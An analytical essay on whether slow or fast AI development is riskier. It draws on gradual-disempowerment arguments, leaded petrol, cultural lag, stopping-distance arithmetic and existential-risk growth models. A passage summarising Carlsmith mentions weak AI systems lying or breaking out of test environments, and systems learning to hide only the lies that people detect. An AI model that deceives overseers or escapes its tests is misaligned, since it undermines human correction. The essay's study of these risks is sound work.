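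These losses reinforce one another. Companies with more money can buy more political influence, politicians can weaken the rules that protected workers, and in a culture that admires efficiency, human involvement can look like a nuisance. People may eventually lose the influence they would need to reverse any of these losses. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests an earlier stage, in which people compete with teams of humans and AI assistants rather than with AI alone. If those teams win business by being more efficient, but their work reflects their members' values less faithfully, important work could come to reflect human values less while humans are still doing part of it.

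"Gradual" here means gradual compared with a sudden takeover. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that AI will develop faster than the rules for it, and that culture will change before people can build up "antibodies" to harmful ideas. Slower progress would reduce those problems, but it would not give firms and governments a lasting reason to need people.

Tom Davidson, who works on the risks of advanced AI, is unconvinced. In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, he points out that people would still own capital after they stopped earning wages. If AIs earned nothing, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs did earn income, governments could tax it and give the money to people. Davidson accepts that power could become concentrated in very few hands, but he can't see how the presidents and company bosses at the top would also lose control if their AIs were truthful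 and did what they were asked. He guesses that all humans losing power despite well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

Defenders of the scenario reply that a person can own something on paper without controlling it. Britain's tax authority collects money in the name of the King, who has very little say in how it is raised or spent. Property also depends on a state willing to enforce it, and a person with no wages to fall back on has more to lose if the state stops doing so. A critic of the royal example answered that English kings did not lose their power by imperceptible steps. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave up power peacefully because they knew what had happened to their predecessors. On that reading, a long decline in someone's power tends to include moments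 that everybody notices.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a similar objection to both the accumulative scenario and gradual disempowerment. He argues that both describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as people noticing what is happening, organising and resisting. His examples include the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, the rioters who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Hollywood writers who won rules on the use of AI in 2023. He also thinks a single worldwide decline is unlikely because he expects countries to differ. Europe's stronger protections for workers, for instance, might soften the loss of jobs.

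The historical cases show that people notice when machines threaten their living. They give less reason to think that people can correct the problem, since Jedlička himself says the direct effect of the early machine-breaking was often short-lived. The textile workers also had some bargaining power because they were still needed, if not always in their old trades. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, a strike would achieve very little because nobody would need the strikers' work.

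Davidson also makes the most direct argument that slowness helps. By the time an AI takeover or a coup is obvious, it may be too late to act. Gradual disempowerment would give people years to understand it, a strong incentive to stop it and advanced AI to help them do so. He therefore thinks much of the work can wait. But when he tries to make the scenario as convincing as possible, he describes people who don't want to hear the truth. They adopt beliefs that justify what their AIs are doing, choose AIs that play down the danger and treat warnings as attacks on their status. A shrinking minority of sensible people keeps some control for a while. If this is plausible, people might have many years to respond and still fail to do so.

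### A century of leaded petrol

Leaded petrol is a test case for what people do with that time. It did enormous harm, which built up over decades, and an expert gave warning at the start. Companies began adding tetraethyl lead to petrol in 1922 to improve engine performance. Angrand, Collins and colleagues (2022) report in *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* that soon afterwards a group of workers exposed to the additive at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, fell severely ill. Four fifths of them had convulsions and five died. Production stopped briefly and then resumed.

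On 21 April 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned a meeting of safety engineers that "conditions will grow worse so gradually" that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed the danger. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* (Mielke, 2018) quotes this speech and Henderson's evidence to a federal hearing a month later, where he said that 999 in 1,000 ordinary doctors would fail to recognise lead poisoning caused by inhalation. The additive stayed on sale, and by 1950 nearly all American petrol contained it.

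For decades hardly anybody could have proved Henderson right, because the tiny quantities of lead that mattered were so hard to measure. Mielke notes that no instrument could measure them before the 1940s. The mass spectrometer that later made this possible came out of the effort to build an atomic bomb. According to *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood*, such measurements became widely available only in the late 1960s and early 1970s. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports that at the peak of leaded petrol use, airborne particles contained 100 to 2,600 times the expected natural concentration of lead.

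The dispute over lead continued after measurements improved. On 23 February 1972 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed limiting lead in petrol to protect health, arguing that the law allowed it to act without irrefutable evidence of harm. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, the official who wrote the proposal had trouble finding scientists willing to support it in public. In 1974 employees of the Ethyl Corporation, which made the lead additive, published an article blaming paint for nearly all the lead in the soil around the houses they studied. Mielke and others later found that lead in Baltimore's soil was concentrated in the inner city, a pattern they linked to traffic.

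The United States began to remove lead from petrol in 1975. Mielke attributes this to catalytic converters, which new cars needed to reduce other pollutants and which lead ruined. Angrand and colleagues also cite the discovery that leaded petrol was poisoning large numbers of children. On both accounts, carmakers now had a practical reason to want unleaded fuel. A much stricter limit on lead in petrol followed on 1 January 1986.

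The benefits came fairly quickly once the removal of lead from petrol began. Average blood lead in the United States fell by more than 90 per cent between 1976 and 1995. The share of children aged one to five with at least 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell from nearly 80 per cent in the late 1970s to less than 5 per cent in the early 1990s. Angrand and colleagues note that limits on lead in paint and plumbing may have contributed, but year by year the decline closely followed the reduction of lead in petrol. The first removal came fifty years after Henderson's warning, and most of the lead was gone from people's blood about twenty years later.

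The rest of the world took longer. In 2002, when the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) and its partners began a campaign to end leaded petrol, 117 countries still used it, according to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021). The campaign helped countries with technical advice and the cost of upgrading refineries, and it overcame resistance from oil dealers and lead producers. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, 99 years after companies introduced the fuel. UNEP estimates that the worldwide ban prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year and benefits the world economy by $2.45 trillion a year. The economic estimate depends partly on a disputed link between lead and crime. Dawn's *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings* traces the estimate to a 2010 study led by scientists at a California university.

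The slowness of this harm eventually gave people time to correct it, but also helped to delay the correction. The sudden deaths at Bayway briefly stopped production, but the slow poisoning of millions of children did not interrupt it for half a century. The correction was also incomplete, because lead from exhausts stayed in city soil. In New Orleans it was still there when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. The flood covered much of the city with cleaner sediment, and children's blood lead later fell.

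Introducing leaded petrol faster would probably still have been worse. How soon scientists learned to measure traces of lead had little to do with how much petrol people were burning. If leaded petrol had taken over in five years instead of twenty-five, more lead would have been in the soil by the time anyone could measure it.

This is one case, and its fame makes it a poor guide to how often slow harms go uncorrected. Historians have little to write about a slow harm that somebody fixed within five years, and they can't write about one that nobody has noticed yet.

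### When slow change gets corrected

With lead, slowness helped only once people could detect the harm, someone with influence wanted to stop it, and governments still could. Detection depends on what people can notice. Suppose a harm grows steadily from zero and becomes irreversible at 100 points, and society needs eight years to respond once alarmed.

| What alarms people | Fast harm: 10 points a year, irreversible in year 10 | Slow harm: 2 points a year, irreversible in year 50 |
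|---|---|---|
| A total of 50 points | Alarm in year 5, response in year 13: too late | Alarm in year 25, response in year 33: in time |
| A rise of at least 5 points in one year | Alarm in year 1, response in year 9: just in time | No alarm at all |

Slowing a harm gives people more time between the alarm and the point of no return if they watch the total, but it can be fatal if they react only to sudden jumps. Doctors in the 1920s could recognise convulsions among refinery workers but had no way to track a small yearly rise in the lead in everybody's blood. Regular measurement lets people watch the total, because records from thirty years ago can reveal a change that nobody felt.

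Measuring a loss of human influence is much harder than measuring lead. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces might not detect small reductions in human control until they have given up authority. It recommends following the same systems over long periods, and notes that researchers still lack a formal definition of what to look for. An officer who approves 98 per cent of a targeting system's suggestions may have checked each one carefully or stopped reading them.

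Someone must also gain from acting, or at least those who could block action must lose too little to do so. For fifty years the companies that sold leaded petrol had a strong interest in continuing, while the harm fell on people who mostly didn't know about it. Catalytic converters changed those incentives, which Henderson's warning had not done. The firms and officials who hand decisions to AI may benefit straight away, while any loss of influence may come later and affect everyone.

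Lead and gradual disempowerment differ most in how they affect people's ability to act. Lead damaged children's brains, but the American government had as much power to regulate fuel in 1975 as in 1925. A slow loss of human influence would weaken people's ability to respond. In the table, people become alarmed by the slow harm in year 25 and have another 25 years to respond. If by year 25 they depend on the machines so much that a response takes 30 years, it comes too late.

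*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of getting it back. People may lack such means even if the law leaves them formally in charge. For example, a ministry that has let AI run its benefits system for ten years may still have the legal power to switch it off, but no staff who know how to pay pensions without it.

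## The view that speed relative to adaptation decides

The sociologist William Ogburn estimated that American law took about half a century to catch up with the machines that were injuring factory workers. In *Social Change* (1922), he called such delays "cultural lag". He argued that in modern times material things, such as machines and factories, usually change before the laws and customs people use to cope with them. Laws and customs that once worked well then do harm, in his view, until people replace them.

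Before industrialisation, there were few accidents at work, and courts could deal with them by asking who had been negligent. During the nineteenth century, employers gained the right to avoid paying if they could show that the worker had accepted the risk on taking the job, that the worker had also been careless, or that a fellow worker had caused the accident. Compensation laws, which pay injured workers almost automatically, worked much better. Ogburn judged that the United States needed them by some time between 1850 and 1870, but most industrial states did not have them until about 1915. Germany had such a scheme by 1884, so ignorance doesn't explain the delay. He suggested that it was partly because industrial workers needed the change but society as a whole had to make it.

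Ogburn measured lag in years, but the harm that builds up during a delay also depends on how fast conditions change. He estimated that about 300,000 men in industrial jobs died between 1870 and 1910, assuming that one in a thousand died each year. The number of these men grew from 3.5 million to 15.5 million in that time. If it had stayed at 3.5 million, the same death rate would have meant about 140,000 deaths. Slower growth would have led to a total between the two, unless it also delayed the reform.

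Ogburn's method is weakest in dating the start of a lag, because someone has to decide when society ought to have adapted. He admitted that this was often a matter of opinion, and that an old arrangement starts to look late as soon as anyone thinks of a better one. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* argues that his idea lasted because it let social scientists appear impartial while taking sides. Osborne, in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, judged the hypothesis scientifically and theoretically unsound, and listed selective bias among its problems. These criticisms count more against cultural lag as a general law than against the compensation case, in which workers were dying and a remedy already existed abroad.

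According to *William Fielding Ogburn*, a summary from the Society for the History of Technology, when change is rapid and continual, new lags can be expected as old ones disappear. Ogburn thought lags might accumulate until people swept away many old arrangements at once in a revolution. He gave reformers the task of speeding up adjustment.

In *The Great Transformation* (1944), the economic historian Karl Polanyi praised the English Crown for slowing the enclosures, in which landowners fenced off open fields and common land, often to graze sheep. He accepted that the enclosures were economic progress, since enclosed land was worth two or three times as much and the wool trade eventually created new work. But families lost their homes and livelihoods straight away, and whether they could find others in time depended on how fast the enclosures came. The Crown tried to hold the enclosures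 back from the 1490s to the 1640s, and later historians called this policy a failure because the landowners won in the end. Polanyi replied that a government often can't choose the direction of a change but may be able to choose its pace, and that slowing the enclosures had saved England from ruin.

Polanyi offered little evidence of how much the Crown had slowed enclosure. By his own account, landowners put their servants on juries, and some escaped a penalty by ploughing a single furrow across a field of grass. The Crown also gave relief to people who had lost their land, which could have helped them however fast enclosure went. His distinction between direction and pace is therefore sounder than the example he used to illustrate it.

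### Losing control through speed

Ogburn and Polanyi worried about people who suffer while society catches up. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener raised a more recent worry, that society might never catch up because events would move too fast for anyone to direct them. He argued that people can lose control of a machine that is no cleverer than they are, because it may finish its task long before they understand its method. He compared this to a car hitting a wall before its driver can react, and concluded that understanding of machines should develop in step with what they can do.

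AI Impacts has turned this worry into an argument for existential risk with four steps:

1. Advancing AI may produce very rapid changes in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
2. Faster change leaves people with less control, because they need time to make choices that are better than random. They need it to notice problems while they are small, to prepare for problems they foresee, and to understand a situation before responding.
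3. Events could become so fast that people have almost no say in them.
4. If people are not continually involved in choosing the future, it will probably be bad by human standards.

"Speed" in this argument can mean four things. AI systems may act faster than the people they replace. New AI systems may arrive faster than earlier technologies of similar importance did. AI may help create other inventions, such as weapons, unusually fast. And these technologies may change society faster than before. One kind of speed can occur without the others. An automatic brake acts faster than any train driver, but a railway can use the same model for thirty years, which gives engineers plenty of time to study it. A company may release a new AI model every few months while most offices still use ten-year-old software.

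The second step is easy to accept. The third is a much larger claim, since losing some control is very different from losing nearly all of it. The fourth depends on what replaces human choice. Someone who pays into a pension fund has no part in its daily decisions but may still do well out of it if the managers are honest and competent. So the argument needs a reason beyond speed to think that fast-moving AI systems would serve people badly.

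### What stopping distances show

AI Impacts illustrates the argument with a car's stopping distance. According to Chalkdust's *Stopping distances in the Highway Code are wrong*, the figures in Britain's official guide for drivers follow a formula in which a car going *v* miles per hour travels *v* feet while the driver reacts and another *v*²/20 feet while the brakes work.

| Speed | Thinking distance | Braking distance | Total |
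|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 20 ft | 20 ft | 40 ft |
| 30 mph | 30 ft | 45 ft | 75 ft |
| 60 mph | 60 ft | 180 ft | 240 ft |
| 70 mph | 70 ft | 245 ft | 315 ft |

Doubling a car's speed from 30 to 60 mph doubles the thinking distance, because the car travels twice as far during the same reaction time. It quadruples the braking distance, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed and steady braking removes the same amount of energy over each foot of road.

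Whether a speed is dangerous depends on how far ahead the driver can see and how quickly the driver can stop the car. Suppose a wall appears 100 feet ahead. By the formula, a driver doing just under 36 mph can stop in time. At 40 mph the car hits the wall at 20 mph, and at 60 mph it hits at about 53 mph. These figures use the Code's reaction time of 0.67 seconds, but the Transport Research Laboratory put the average at 1.5 seconds, according to Brake's *New figures show Highway Code falls short on stopping distances*. With this slower reaction, the highest safe speed falls to about 28 mph. If the driver can see 200 feet ahead and reacts as quickly as the Code assumes, it rises to about 54 mph.

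For a society, the thinking distance corresponds to noticing a problem and deciding what to do, and the braking distance to carrying out the decision. AI Impacts is concerned with the first, but at motorway speeds braking accounts for most of the stopping distance, nearly 80 per cent at 70 mph by the figures in RAC's *Stopping distances*. American compensation laws are a better example of a slow reaction. No general state law was in force before 1910, but forty states had one by 1920, so nearly all of the half-century passed before the first states acted. Nothing suggests that the time a society needs to carry out a decision grows with the square of the speed of change, as a car's braking distance does with its speed.

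### Between the warning and the danger

How well people can anticipate a danger depends partly on whether problems appear early. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith uses the term "warning shots" for cases in which a fairly weak AI system tries to gain power in unintended ways, for instance by lying or breaking out of a test environment, and people catch and correct it. Carlsmith would prefer such cases to come early, while the systems are easier to control and researchers still have time to work out what went wrong. If highly capable systems follow soon after the first serious warning, researchers and policymakers will have less time to act on it.

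Suppose AI has to double in capability three times between the first clear warning and real danger. People have three years to respond if each doubling takes a year, but only nine months if each takes three months. A government that needs two years to pass and enforce a law would be in time in the first case and 15 months too late in the second, although the warning and the danger are the same. Some responses are much quicker than legislation. For example, Carlsmith notes that a company can decide to recall a product very fast.

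Carlsmith doesn't think slow progress would make AI safe. People who recognise a problem may still fail to solve it. If developers punish a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems will be better at predicting which misbehaviour people would catch, so the warnings may stop while the problem remains. And some companies or governments may press ahead even when everyone understands the danger. Carlsmith compares this with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, national and international leaders began to pay attention in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, yet the problem was still getting worse when he wrote.

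### A century of change in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They base this on how fast the world's total research effort could grow. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. They estimated in early 2025 that the research effort AI could supply was growing at least 25-fold a year. While AI's share is small, its growth hardly affects the total. Once AI contributes about as much as people do, the total starts to grow at something like AI's rate.

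Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because discoveries get harder as a field matures and researchers duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of progress into ten years would require total research effort to rise about 600-fold over that time. In their cautious scenario, AI's research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches that of humans, or roughly ten-million-fold in ten years. To allow for slow laboratory work and clinical trials, they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, which the cautious scenario still exceeds by a factor of about a thousand.

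This forecast is about research, which can speed up a great deal before daily life does. MacAskill and Moorhouse count progress as an average over all fields, so a century's worth could come mostly from mathematics, computer science and simulations while medicine moved much more slowly. Parliaments and workers might have less to adapt to in such a decade than if the events of 1925 to 2025 were squeezed into ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect factories and robots to multiply quickly, but that is a further step in their argument.

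Their case that speed would harm decisions relies on delays that AI may do little to shorten. Treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and leaders serve for years at a time. They also quote Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over the Cuban missile crisis and believed that if the Americans had had to decide within twenty-four hours, they would have taken a quite different and much riskier course. This example isolates speed unusually well, because the missiles and the two governments would have been the same, but it is one participant's opinion about something that didn't happen. In their version of the crisis at ten times the speed, President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. He has far less control than the real Kennedy had, but still some, so this version supports the second step of the AI Impacts argument better than the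 third.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest slowing the period of fastest change, through regulation or by having one group of countries build a lead large enough to let it pause. They also suggest starting sooner, because faster progress on AI software now would leave fewer easy improvements for later. That could spread the change over more years and lower its peak speed. Someone who worries about speed can therefore support some kinds of acceleration.

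### An adaptive limit of five to ten years

These arguments include no estimate of how fast is too fast. A 2023 post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, gave one. Its author argued that the economy can absorb new technology only up to a certain rate, because prices, jobs and investment take years to adjust. Going faster than this "adaptive limit", the author argued, brings no extra benefit and adds risks such as mass unemployment. The author thought the economy would need five to ten years to adapt to the first version of ChatGPT, but its successor, GPT-4, came out about three months later. On this view, OpenAI could have held GPT-4 back until between 2028 and 2033 without any loss to society.

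The figure of five to ten years comes from a short list that the author called a "rough intuition". Students spend three to six years at university, workers change jobs every five to ten years, politicians face re-election on a similar timescale, badly adapted companies can survive for five to ten years, and large government projects take two to ten. The list doesn't include any measurements of how long economies have taken to adapt to past changes.

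The item about jobs points to a shorter time. If workers change jobs every five to ten years, 10 to 20 per cent of them do so each year. In the discussion below the post, the author guessed that the first ChatGPT would shift about 10 per cent of labour to different work and that GPT-4 would shift another 4 per cent. At the ordinary rate, 14 per cent of workers change jobs in less than a year and a half. Many of the workers affected would need new skills or have to move to another town, which could make the adjustment much slower, but an estimate should then start from how long retraining and moving take.

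Readers also objected that companies don't have to finish adapting to one model before they start on the next. They can skip the first and adapt to the second, much as some developing countries went straight to mobile phones without building many landlines. Waiting might even have led companies to waste money on procedures designed for the weaker system. Another reader pointed out that going faster does have a benefit, because better AI would help programmers and researchers within weeks.

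The author also proposed limiting growth in the computing used to train the largest AI models to 58 per cent a year. GPT-4 would then have arrived in March 2029. But the author took this number from a suggestion by Jaime Sevilla of the research group Epoch AI rather than deriving it from the five to ten years. Over that period, the limit would still allow a tenfold to hundredfold increase in computing. An economy can surely adapt only so fast, but the post doesn't show how fast.

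### A strong and a moderate version

The strong version of this view is that society can cope with any amount of change that comes slowly enough, and that danger begins only when change outruns adaptation. The LessWrong author comes close to this, telling a sceptical reader that the economy will adapt if AI stays below the proposed speed limit. Polanyi wrote that the rate of change compared with the rate of adjustment determines the net effect. But he was discussing an improvement that he thought good for the country in the long run, and the strong version is most believable when people already accept where the change will lead. It doesn't address objections to the result itself, such as a world in which people have slowly lost all their influence.

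Small, fast changes are also a problem for this view. A dance craze can spread across a country in two weeks, long before any school or parliament has discussed it, and do no harm.

On the moderate version, size matters because it affects relative speed. If the time available is fixed, a larger change has to happen faster. A larger change can also take longer to adapt to. A typist may need a week to get used to a new keyboard but three years to learn a new trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse hold this version most clearly. They worry about how much change would arrive in a decade and how poorly human decision-making would keep up, but they don't claim that a faster century would be worse overall. Speed matters less to Carlsmith, who thinks it makes the danger worse but expects serious danger without it.

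Both versions leave out the power of the technology. Chalkdust notes that a vehicle's weight doesn't appear in the stopping-distance formula, so a heavy lorry and a small car at the same speed would need the same distance to stop. Relative speed would determine whether either could avoid the wall, but if neither could, the lorry would do far more damage. Similarly, relative speed may largely determine whether society loses control of a technology, while the technology's power determines how much harm follows.

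### Past technologies and deliberate control

AI Impacts notes that the argument from speed seems to support concern about a wide range of technologies and may be a poor guide to which of them deserve it. Smartphones spread through rich countries in about a decade, faster than schools or lawmakers could agree what to do about them, but they never endangered civilisation. Neither did factory machinery, although the law lagged behind it for half a century and it killed a great many workers.

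The factory deaths fit the second step of the argument, that fast change will often cause harm before people correct it. The third step, in which people have almost no say in events, applies to neither case. Owners, judges and voters made all the important decisions about factories, though slowly. Past technologies neither refute nor support the claim that AI could leave people without control, because they include no example of such a loss. Slow legislation in the past is not enough evidence for a claim about the end of civilisation.

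The argument is also a useful guide only if people can tell in advance which changes are too fast. After a disaster, anyone can find a law that should have come sooner, so a theory of lag can end up resting on selected cases.

AI Impacts also raises the objection that deliberate steering may have played little part in civilisation's survival. Perhaps people have survived mainly because they lacked the means to destroy themselves, or because markets and customs adjusted without planning. If so, losing the ability to steer would do less harm than the argument assumes.

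Deliberate action has reduced some harms. In a group of American iron and steel plants that Ogburn cited, the accident rate fell by about half between 1912 and 1917, as compensation laws spread and gave employers a financial reason to prevent injuries. He did not attribute the whole fall to the laws, and safety in steelworks has little bearing on whether civilisation survives. The missile crisis is more relevant, because leaders on both sides used the time they had to find a way out. But governments had also deliberately created that danger by building the weapons.

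Even if most past adjustment was unplanned, unplanned adjustment also takes time. Workers have to hear about new jobs and move to them, and customs that serve people badly may last until a new generation grows up. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that institutions usually learn by trial and error over human lifetimes, which would be too slow if a century of change were compressed into much less time. Very fast change would hinder that learning as much as it would hinder planning, unless AI also sped up the learning.

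## When faster development lowers total risk and when it raises it

Faster change leaves less time to adapt, but it can also mean less time in danger. A mountaineer risks storms on every day spent high up and loose rock on every stretch climbed. Climbing faster reduces the days exposed to storms but not the amount of loose rock to cross, and a hurried climber may be more likely to slip. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan uses a similar comparison for the development of advanced AI.

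In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risk from transition risk, which he called step risk. State risk grows the longer a condition lasts. For example, as EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains, the chance that an asteroid hits Earth rises with every year in which nobody can deflect one. Transition risk generally doesn't depend on how long the transition takes. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the creation of the first superintelligence as a step risk. Delaying it could give researchers more time to make it safe, but would also leave humanity exposed for longer to other dangers.

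Natural dangers give little reason to hurry. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the chance of natural dangers wiping out humanity is less than one in 870,000 per year, or about one in 8,700 per century. The case for speed therefore depends mainly on dangers people have created and still live with, such as nuclear arsenals.

### Adding up danger by level instead of by year

The usual way to add up risk is year by year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add it up by level of technology. Suppose the hazard rate at a certain level is 1 per cent a year. A society that takes four years to pass through that level adds 0.04 to the area under its hazard curve, while one that takes two years adds 0.02. Each level contributes its hazard rate divided by the speed of progress there. If the hazard *h* depends only on the technology level *A*, and society moves through the levels at speed *v*, then

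∫ *h*(*A*) d*t* = ∫ [*h*(*A*) / *v*] d*A*.

The area under the hazard rate curve is the *cumulative hazard*, which is close to the cumulative risk when it is small. A society that keeps advancing passes through every level of technology once, so moving faster through any level lowers the total, even if the next levels are more dangerous. People living through the acceleration would see the hazard rate rise and might think that humanity had become less likely to survive. In this model they would be wrong, because they would face the same dangers sooner but for less time.

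Speed does not change the total risk if progress itself is dangerous and the hazard rate is proportional to its speed. A society that moves twice as fast then faces twice the danger each year for half as many years. The economist Charles Jones uses this assumption in a model that he compares to Russian roulette. If a player spins the cylinder before every shot, the chance of surviving six shots is the same whether they come a minute or a year apart. In this case, the reply that slow changes add up to the same total is exactly right, because the risk depends on how far society advances and not on how fast.

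If the hazard rate rises more than in proportion to speed, going faster raises the total risk. Moving twice as fast might mean four times the danger each year for half as many years, which doubles the total. This could happen if two experiments are more dangerous at the same time than one after the other, perhaps because the same few inspectors have to watch both.

In 2024, Trammell and Aschenbrenner argued that speeding up all sectors together makes an existential catastrophe less likely, except when policy fails badly or the acceleration itself creates risk. In the December 2025 version of their paper, they focus instead on the growth rate that minimises risk. They object that other studies treat standing still as perfectly safe, which it can't be if any dangerous technology already exists.

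The business newsletter 2PM's *On “Existential Risk and Growth”* (2026) quotes a passage from this version on what happens when danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. Faster growth then increases transition risk, and the safest growth rate may be finite, though it is still above zero if there is any state risk. Faster growth brings both more consumption and less risk up to that rate, but beyond it society has to choose between more consumption and less risk.

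### A passage with both kinds of danger

Many changes would carry both state risk and transition risk. The following example uses invented numbers to show how they combine. A society has to cover a distance *D*, which stands for the size of the change, at speed *v*. Its hazard rate is *a* + *b*·*v*ᶻ per year, where *a* is the state hazard, *b* sets the scale of the transition hazard, and *z* is how steeply the transition hazard rises with speed. The passage takes *D*/*v* years, so the cumulative hazard is

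*D* × (*a*/*v* + *b*·*v*ᶻ⁻¹).

The table uses a distance of 10 and sets both *a* and *b* to 0.001. The cumulative risk is in brackets.

| Speed | Years taken | Cumulative hazard if *z* = 1 | Cumulative hazard if *z* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.11 (10.4%) | 0.101 (9.6%) |
| 1 | 10 | 0.02 (2.0%) | 0.02 (2.0%) |
| 10 | 1 | 0.011 (1.1%) | 0.101 (9.6%) |

When *z* is 1, going faster always lowers total risk, but by less and less, because the transition hazard adds 0.01 at any speed. When *z* is 2, the safest speed is 1, and going ten times faster raises the risk as much as going ten times slower. The safest speed also depends on how dangerous the present is. If the state hazard were a quarter as high and *z* were 2, the safest speed would be half as high.

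The size of the change multiplies every figure in the table, so doubling the distance doubles the cumulative hazard at any speed. Doubling the speed multiplies the cumulative hazard by between ½ and 2ᶻ⁻¹. Speed can therefore have a larger proportional effect than size only if *z* is above 2 and society is already moving fast enough for transition risk to dominate. With *z* at 3, doubling the speed from 2 to 4 raises the cumulative hazard from 0.045 to about 0.163, or 3.6 times.

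If the time is fixed instead of the speed, doubling the size also doubles the speed, and with *z* at 2 the transition part of the cumulative hazard quadruples. The formula also treats every unit of distance as equally dangerous, but in the AI scenario Gan uses, three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the capability scale. If later stages are more dangerous, doubling the distance at a fixed speed more than doubles the risk.

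### Why a richer society might make itself safer

Getting through a dangerous period quickly is most useful if a safer one follows. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a draft posted in 2019, Aschenbrenner gave an economic reason to expect this. He argued that existential risk follows a Kuznets curve, an upside-down U in which risk rises and then falls as societies get richer. Poorer societies accept dangerous technologies because they badly need what these produce. As people get richer, an extra pound is worth less to them and they have more to lose, so they become willing to give up more for safety.

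In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later model, new technology raises both the amount people could consume and the hazard rate. A planner decides how much of that consumption to give up for safety, for example by banning risky production methods or paying for pandemic detection. At first the planner gives up nothing, and the hazard rate rises. Once society is rich enough, the planner starts making sacrifices and the hazard rate falls. Faster growth makes that turning point come sooner. It also makes the future more valuable, so a planner who learns that growth will speed up has a reason to spend more on safety immediately.

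Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a simulation in which technology grows by 2 per cent a year and the hazard rate, now about 0.1 per cent a year, peaks in about 25 years. The chance of long-term survival is about 65 per cent. Jumping ten years ahead today would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, and this gain would disappear if the jump itself carried a chance of catastrophe of just over 1 per cent.

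In the simulation, the share of possible consumption that people keep falls by at least 1.2 per cent a year after the turning point. Two centuries later, they would be giving up over 90 per cent of what they could consume. They would be at most about five times richer, although technology could have made them more than fifty times richer. It is hard to imagine any government asking for that sacrifice.

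Long-term survival requires the hazard rate to keep falling towards zero. With a constant hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and a one in 22,000 chance of lasting ten thousand. The hazard also has to fall fast enough that its sum over all future years is finite.

In the model, this depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called gamma. If gamma is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. Above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and wellbeing approaches a limit. Further consumption is then worth very little compared with protecting the future, so the planner keeps reducing the hazard. At 1, the hazard still falls towards zero, but too slowly to prevent an eventual catastrophe, and below 1 it levels off above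 zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, which they describe as a central estimate from economic research.

### Whether the danger eventually falls

The model also assumes that a society could always lower the hazard rate by holding its consumption steady and putting all its gains from new technology into safety. Without this assumption, people in the model could prevent an eventual catastrophe only by giving up consumption altogether. In his original paper, Aschenbrenner accepted that catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk grows strongly with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish rapidly.

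The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the Kuznets curve is the best argument for expecting the danger to pass, according to a forum *Summary* of his work. But he objects that Aschenbrenner's original model ties existential risk to consumption, while the most worrying risks probably come from the growth of technology. The later model partly answers this objection, because it has technology raise the hazard directly. It still assumes that a rich society can buy enough safety, and that assumption is the hardest part of the model to check in advance.

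If the hazard never falls far enough, a catastrophe will eventually happen at any speed of development, and speed can affect only when it happens. In slides for a 2025 talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down.

Even if a dangerous stage of technology leads to safety, whether entering it lowers total risk can depend on how far ahead one looks. Suppose today's technology carries a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, while the next stage carries 1 per cent a year for twenty years and then leads to complete safety. If society goes ahead, the total risk is about 18 per cent over any period of twenty years or more. If it stays where it is, the risk is about 5 per cent over fifty years and 63 per cent over a thousand. The two choices are equally risky over about 200 years.

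A commenter in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* worried about a case like this, with little danger now and a very high peak later, and suggested flattening the peak by spending a larger share of resources on safety without changing the rate of growth.

2PM concludes from the 2025 paper that a technological pause merely increases the time society is exposed to danger. That would be true if nothing else improved during the pause. Stopping forever would be dangerous, but a temporary pause can still lower the total risk. At a state hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, a ten-year pause adds 0.01 to the cumulative hazard. If the stage ahead carries a cumulative hazard of 0.2, the pause lowers the total as long as it cuts that stage's hazard by more than 5 per cent.

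### When some technologies move faster than others

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic result applies only if everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. Suppose a way to make dangerous viruses will arrive in 2035 and a vaccine against them in 2040. If both arrive three years earlier, the world still spends five years without protection. If only the way to make viruses arrives three years earlier, the world spends eight years without protection.

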